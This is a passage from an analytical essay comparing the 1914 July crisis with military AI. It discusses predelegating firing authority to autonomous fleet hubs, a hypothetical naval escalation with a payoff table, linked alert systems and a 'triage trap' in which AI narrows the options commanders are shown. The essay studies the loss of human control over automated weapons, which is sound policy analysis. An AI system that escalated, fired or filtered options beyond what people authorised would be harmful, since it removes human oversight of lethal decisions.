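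Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, compared leaders' messages from two crises that led to war, in 1914 and 1950, with messages from three that did not, in 1911, 1948 and 1962. They scored the messages on a scale from rigid, with only crude distinctions, to flexible, with a wide range of information taken into account. Scores were lower in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, scores fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

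This fits the idea that stress made leaders think less clearly in 1914, but five crises are a small sample. Simpler messages may also be a result of the decision to go to war rather than a cause of it, since a leader who has already chosen war has fewer considerations to weigh.

Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found a different distortion in British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents from 1914. Writers exaggerated the language about power when they reported the other side's statements and toned it down when they reported their own side's. Readers in both countries therefore saw a more threatening enemy than the original words justified. Haste could have made this worse, because a rushed official is more likely to rely on a summary than to read the whole document, but a biased summary can also mislead an official with plenty of time.

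In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, the political scientist Alexander George (1986) reviews the psychology behind such results. He explains that moderate stress can improve performance, but beyond some point, which varies with the person and the task, people notice less, think more rigidly and look less far ahead. They can often recover if they have time. When President Harry Truman heard that China had entered the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents and only afterwards began to deal with the problem. George also warns that most of the experiments used students, who often worked alone on simple tasks, whereas leaders have experience and advisers.

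### Hours and seconds

Hours alone are a poor measure of time pressure, because some checks take much longer than others. The table compares the time before the next step with the time people would need to make one check. The checking times are illustrative, and the flash-war figures come from the earlier model of escalating replies.

| Situation | Time before the next step | Time for one check | Complete checks possible |
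|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia's ultimatum | 48 hours | 9 hours | 5 |
| Russia's ultimatum | 12 hours | 9 hours | 1 |
| Warning of a ballistic missile attack | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 |
| Flash war | 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 0 |

By this measure, an officer with half an hour's warning and a telephone was under less pressure than a Russian minister with twelve hours and a telegraph. The officer's mistake could do far more damage, and a missile fired from a nearby submarine might leave him no time to check. But a person in any of the first three situations could find something out before acting, which nobody could do in a flash war.

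The July crisis is good evidence about people who can make only a few checks, but it also shows them missing mistakes they had time to catch. On 25 July, while approving measures against Austria-Hungary, Nicholas added the Baltic fleet to the list in his own hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilizing this fleet would be a hostile act towards Germany. The Russian fleet was much weaker than the German one, but Holsti thinks Wilhelm felt genuinely threatened by it. Wilhelm refused Bethmann Hollweg's plea to leave the German fleet in Norway, writing that Russian torpedo boats could close the straits into the Baltic within sixteen hours. He also recalled Port Arthur, where the Japanese had surprised a Russian fleet in 1904.

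Someone approving an automated weapon's settings could, like the tsar, overlook how a small change will look to a rival. Supervisors are also likely to check alarms badly if they are tired and afraid that the enemy will strike first. More time would help them, though the ministers who let the Baltic fleet through had several days to reconsider.

None of this evidence is about machines that fight without a human decision. In 1914, governments gave orders before their armies attacked, and tired ministers could still be persuaded or change their minds. A drone's software does not get tired, and it pauses only if somebody has programmed it to. Vienna could have given Serbia another day by sending a telegram. A government in a flash war could not gain time that way once the shooting had started, so it would have to build delays into its weapons beforehand.

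1914 becomes relevant again if the first exchange ends and leaders must decide whether to go on fighting. They might have hours or days, but they would be working from incomplete reports and might have slept very little. How long they felt able to wait would depend on what they thought the enemy could do next. In the last week before the war, the leaders of 1914 wrongly believed that their enemies could strike a decisive blow.

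## How far military AI resembles the railways of 1914

War plans built around railways made waiting risky in 1914 and left leaders with few alternatives, though the railways did not themselves start the First World War. Whether that history applies to AI depends on how alike the two technologies are. The closest comparison is in Francis Gavin's 2017 chapter *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, which sets the railways of 1914 beside cyber weapons. Most of its points also apply to AI, some in modified form.

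### Similarities

Gavin describes both railways and cyber weapons as enabling technologies. Trains delivered soldiers to the front in 1914, but the number and quality of the soldiers mattered more than the speed of the trains. A cyberattack can disable an enemy's command system but cannot occupy a country.

Most military AI also supports other weapons. In its 2026 attack on Iran, the US military used Anthropic's Claude with Palantir's Maven, a system that finds possible targets in satellite images and other intelligence. The international relations scholar Jon Lindsay writes, in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026), that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But missiles and bombs did the damage, and the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the United States ran down its stocks of some weapons just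 as rapidly. A drone that picks its own targets is different because the AI is part of the weapon.

Railways and computer networks both began as civilian technologies, and people were slow to understand their military uses. Gavin warns that clumsy limits on cyber tools could sacrifice large economic benefits. Limits on AI carry the same risk, but a military has less control over a commercial AI model than the German army had over its trains. The General Staff revised its timetable once a year and cleared civilian traffic off the lines when war came. An AI company may replace its model several times a year, and officers may know less about how the new version behaves than Moltke's staff knew about their trains.

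Both technologies also tie societies together. Such ties, which some people expect to prevent war, did not do so in 1914. They create weak points that an enemy can attack, and digital ones are harder to find. In *What the First World War Can Teach Us about Misjudging Tech* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2020), Eugene Scherbakov compares railways with satellites. A satellite depends on power supplies and networks on the ground, so a group that attacked one of these could unintentionally blind a missile-warning satellite.

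Scherbakov takes another example from James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist. In a conventional war, Russia might attack American warning satellites to get its non-nuclear missiles past US defences, and the United States might then think a nuclear attack was coming. Military AI adds more hidden links, because a program that combines data from many sensors can go wrong when any one sensor does.

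Finally, Gavin argues that railways and military AI both compress time. Each takes years to build and then greatly speeds up a war. But railways shortened journeys, while AI mostly shortens the work of sorting intelligence, choosing targets and drafting plans. It does not make ships move faster. In 1914 the railways made each extra day of discussion riskier, but people still did the discussing, whereas AI could take over part of it.

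### What a rival can see

Gavin thinks the biggest difference between railways and cyber weapons is how visible mobilization is. In 1914 it was fairly clear who was mobilizing, how, and for what purpose. Tracks and wagons are large and expensive, and intelligence services could count them. A new line towards a border warned the neighbours and gave them time to respond. Trains can go only where the tracks go, and nobody can attack anonymously by rail. Cyber weapons, by contrast, are easy to hide and quick to adapt. Their strength lies mainly in software and skilled people, so it is hard to measure before an attack. The attacker may also be hard to identify afterwards.

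Military AI falls somewhere in between, because a destroyer is at least as easy to see as a train, but its software is harder to see. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz notes that a system's level of autonomy is "not directly observable", and that it is hard to convince a rival that an accident caused by software really was an accident.

German officers grew more anxious with each report of Russian preparations, and they could estimate from Russia's building programme when their own advantage would end. But because mobilization by rail was visible, governments could also negotiate about it. Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilizing, and its intelligence officers had a good chance of finding out whether Russia had done so. A government that asked a rival to switch its fleet's weapons out of automatic mode would have no similar way to check.

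AI is also much less rigid than a railway. An operator can change a weapon's settings in minutes, whereas nobody could have turned the German army round that quickly. But an altered system may not work well. Janes reports that when the American destroyer *Carney* was shooting down missiles and drones in the Red Sea, technicians and tactics instructors ashore helped its crew adapt the way they used the Aegis combat system. A commander without such help can easily order a software change in the middle of a crisis, but the new plan will be untested, which is the problem Moltke raised when the Kaiser wanted to send the army east.

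### What could play the timetable's part

The railway timetable let specialists settle military choices in advance and made stopping harder, and predelegation can do the same. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that human approval is the wrong safeguard, because it is far too late by the time a person is reviewing a particular strike. If they are right, people make the important choices when they set the system's rules.

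Predelegation can leave leaders with less control than the railway timetables did, because the armies of 1914 still needed a signed order before they moved, while a predelegated weapon needs no further order. It is also easier to undo, since revoking permission does not leave thousands of men and horses stranded along the railways without food.

Much depends on what the permission covers. Jeremy Robertson, commander of the USS *Carney*, said the crew had "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" to deal with an anti-ship ballistic missile, according to Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. That left no time to consult Washington. He told reporters, including one from Task & Purpose, that he needed complete confidence in his watch officers and the ship's systems.

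Letting an AI system shoot down a missile resembles France's mobilization in 1914, which prepared the army to fight but kept it behind the frontier. Letting it attack whoever launched the missile is more like the German plan, in which mobilization led directly to the invasion of Belgium.

Linked alert systems could have a similar effect. Suppose two navies each program their systems to raise their alert level to match the other's, and to lower it only on a human order. If one system overestimates the other side's level by one step, it raises its own, and the other follows. The next such error raises both again. Each rule looks prudent, but together they let the alert level rise automatically and fall only when a human intervenes.

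The best-known Cold War systems automated links within one country's forces. Horowitz describes an American system that, once a person activated it, automatically passed launch orders to commanders in the field. The Soviet Perimeter system looked for signs of a nuclear attack, not for a change in American alert levels. People still decided how each country responded to the other's alerts, as they had in St Petersburg and Berlin in 1914.

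The nearest match to the German war plan is an attack that will fail if a government delays it. If a drone finds a mobile missile launcher, the information is useful only until the launcher moves. A cyber weapon can also lose its value suddenly because, as Scherbakov points out, an enemy that learns of it can quickly build a defence. Discovery is probably more likely in a crisis, when everyone is checking their networks.

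AI could shorten the useful life of cyberweapons that rely on secret software flaws. Ferguson reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. A government that knew of the flaw could once have kept it in reserve for years. As more defenders use such models, it would have to use the flaw soon or expect them to find and fix it.

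### A crisis at sea

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), Vox journalist Joshua Keating describes a wargame that shows why a commander might want predelegation. In the game, a Chinese maritime militia has fired on an American helicopter, and commanders can't follow all the ships and aircraft nearby. The commander of a Chinese naval force asks permission to switch on an AI hub that can coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and fire in response to threats.

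Such a hub is plausible. China is building AI into its warship management systems, according to a SIPRI analysis cited by the Irregular Warfare Center. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the Chinese military is also developing prototypes that track ships and strike targets.

In a hypothetical crisis, two navies, Blue and Red, each have ten ships near a disputed strait, and each fleet has an AI hub. A missile takes two minutes to fly from one fleet to the other. Each capital needs thirty minutes to learn what has happened and send an order. On the third night, a Red drone mistakes a flare for gunfire and shoots at a Blue helicopter.

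| Time | Without predelegation | With predelegation |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Ships may shoot down missiles and drones, but only the capital can order an attack on a ship | Blue allows its hub to attack any ship whose weapons fire on a Blue unit; Red suspects this and gives its own hub the same authority |
| Third night, 2.00 a.m. | Red's drone fires on the helicopter | Red's drone fires on the helicopter |
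| 20 seconds later | A Blue destroyer shoots down the drone | Blue's hub shoots down the drone and fires missiles at the ship that launched it |
| 1 minute | Both fleets report to their capitals | Red's hub detects the missiles and fires back |
| 5 minutes | Nobody has fired again | Both fleets have lost ships |
| 30 minutes | Leaders learn about a lost drone | Leaders learn about a battle |

Without predelegation, leaders can treat the shooting as an accident. But withholding that authority is risky, because if Red meant to attack, Blue might lose much of its fleet before its leaders replied. To avoid that risk, Blue gave its hub more authority.

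Lock-in began before the first missile, when Red copied Blue and switched on its own hub. Until then, Blue could safely have switched its hub off. Afterwards, a government that switched off alone would have left its ships waiting thirty minutes for permission to answer an attack that takes two minutes. In the two days before the first missile, both governments could still have switched off their hubs within minutes. After it, nobody had time to intervene.

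Suspicion alone can bring this about, as the made-up numbers in the table show. Each is the number of ships Blue expects to lose during the crisis.

| | Red's hub is off | Red's hub is on |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue's hub is off** | 1 | 6 |
| **Blue's hub is on** | 2 | 4 |

If Red's hub is off, Blue does better to leave its own off, because an active hub can turn a mishap into a battle. If Red's hub is on, Blue does better to switch on too. If *q* is the chance that Red's hub is on, Blue expects to lose 1 + 5*q* ships with its hub off and 2 + 2*q* with it on, so it will switch on when *q* is more than one third.

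This calculation works like the earlier one about striking first, but neither government needs to be considering an attack. Blue would leave its hub off if it could see that Red's was off. Because it can't, it will switch its hub on if it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Red's is on. Red's admirals can follow this reasoning, so they have good grounds to suspect that Blue's hub is on.

Switching off is dangerous only because the enemy may not have done the same. Better defences would therefore help more than a better off switch. If they cut Blue's losses from six ships to four when only Red's hub was on, Blue would have no reason to switch on its own hub, even if it was certain that Red's was on.

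### Whether institutions would prevent it

Gavin warns against blaming technology for a war with political causes. Germany's ambitions alarmed its neighbours, France wanted Alsace and Lorraine back, Austria-Hungary feared Serbian nationalism, and Russia hoped to gain from the Ottoman Empire's decline. He advises governments to study a rival's aims before its weapons.

He is also struck by how few institutions Europe had in 1914. The great powers had no United Nations where enemies could discuss their differences and no NATO to coordinate allies. Their governments had nothing like the American National Security Council, where civilians and soldiers can compare plans. Armies could move much faster than before, but governments had not improved as much at sharing and assessing information.

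A security council would probably have helped most, since it might have told Bethmann Hollweg about the attack on Liège long before the end of July. A United Nations would probably have had less influence on the ministers in Vienna, who had written demands they meant Serbia to refuse. In the crisis at sea, a council could ask what the hub was allowed to attack before letting anyone switch it on. A hotline between the capitals would be useful after the drone was lost, but it could not stop a battle that was over in five minutes.

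Lindsay is more hopeful about institutions. His 2023 article "War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus" concerns the institutional context of military automation. In the piece that Georgia Tech republished, he argues that digital systems are only as good as the organizations that use them. The United States was able to use AI against Iran because it had spent decades learning to gather intelligence, analyse targets and coordinate its forces. Many people still have to keep such systems running, and "commanders still command". He thinks that greater use of AI makes people more important in war.

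Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) give an economic reason in *Prediction and Judgment*. AI makes prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, and both may be scarce in war. They therefore expect uncertainty and organizational friction "rather than rapid robotic wars", according to their abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022). On this view, a navy that tried to run its whole fleet through one hub would spend much of its time correcting the hub's mistakes.

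This is a good argument against expecting machines to fight wars by themselves. It is a weaker argument against lock-in, because the railway timetable also needed a capable organization. The General Staff's careful preparation made mobilization possible, but it also meant that nobody could prepare a different plan quickly.

People can also stay in command and still have few options, as the Kaiser did on 1 August 1914. A January 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which an AI system determines which options commanders see. This differs from trusting a machine's advice too much, because commanders cannot consider options they are never shown.

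The Iran war provides evidence for both sides. On 28 February 2026 an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary military assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that part of a former base had become a school. The site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and it remains unclear whether AI contributed. The strike supports Lindsay's view that organizations matter more than machines, but also shows that an experienced organization can miss a terrible mistake.

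An enemy can also attack the organization itself. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect data and judgment to become attractive targets. Gavin worries that a government blinded by a cyberattack might assume the worst and find it harder to end the fighting.

### Secure nuclear forces

Unlike any government in 1914, a country with nuclear missiles on submarines can lose a war and still destroy the winner. This greatly reduces the reward for going first.

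Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. This may be why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has talked about Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting than the United States does. A dictator might also want to automate if he doubts that his soldiers would obey an order to launch.

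But Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a country could become less confident in its ability to retaliate if AI could reliably find its submerged missile submarines. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) adds that fear of being left behind may lead states to rely more heavily on AI.

Horowitz doubts that AI will make secure forces, such as mobile launchers and submarines, easy to destroy. A launcher could move before a weapon reached it, and tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors as well as better batteries and electronics. He is probably right about the near future, but exaggerated fears of AI could still do harm. Ferguson thinks it almost certain that news reports exaggerate what AI did in the Iran war and that they frighten America's adversaries anyway.

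One insecure government is enough to make a crisis dangerous, as Germany's was in 1914. Horowitz acknowledges that the countries least sure of their ability to retaliate may also be the least willing to agree to human control of nuclear launches.

His argument also does little to show that the ships in the strait would be safe. Blue could lose ten destroyers in an afternoon even if its missile submarines were impossible to find. Nuclear weapons might even make Red bolder, if it expected Blue to accept losing a few ships to avoid a nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but that fighting at machine speed could make people more likely to choose war.

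A battle at sea could also spread to nuclear forces. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons may together threaten mobile nuclear missiles, even if no one has used a nuclear weapon. Horowitz replies that nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of a rapid conventional defeat. He accepts that this is less reassuring when conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

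Nuclear weapons weaken the comparison with 1914 most when leaders must choose between a limited fight and a general war. They weaken it less at the start of a clash, when commanders may fear losing ships or aircraft long before they fear losing their country.

### Ferguson's precedent

Ferguson has written a history of the First World War, but he does not use the July crisis as a precedent for AI, and his paper mentions 1914 only as the year the US Federal Trade Commission was founded. His precedent is the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons and nearly fought over Cuba. In his comparison, Taiwan takes the place of Cuba because Taiwan's factories make nearly all of the most advanced computer chips.

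The Cold War nuclear competition is a better precedent than 1914 in some ways. The United States and the Soviet Union had weapons that could destroy each other, and they later agreed to limit them. Ferguson wants the United States and China to reach a similar agreement on AI much sooner. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China should negotiate now because being behind makes it vulnerable.

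Missiles, however, are as poor an analogy for software as trains are. Gavin observes that arms control relied on counting and verifying equipment, which nobody can do with cyber weapons. Inspectors might be able to count advanced chips and the machines that make them, but they could not tell from the chips whether a fleet's AI hub had permission to fire.

Ferguson's account of why China might act also has something in common with 1914, although he compares the American lead in AI with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks China may decide to take control of the Taiwan Strait soon, perhaps by asserting a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, because every delay increases the risk of an American cyberattack. German leaders similarly thought in 1914 that waiting would favour their enemies.

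But Germany expected Russia to overtake it, whereas China has reason to hope it will catch up with the United States. Anthropic estimated that foreign and open-source models would match Mythos within six to eighteen months. American companies will have newer models by then, so China may remain behind. But if Chinese leaders expect the gap to narrow and do not expect the United States to attack first, they have a reason to wait that German leaders lacked.
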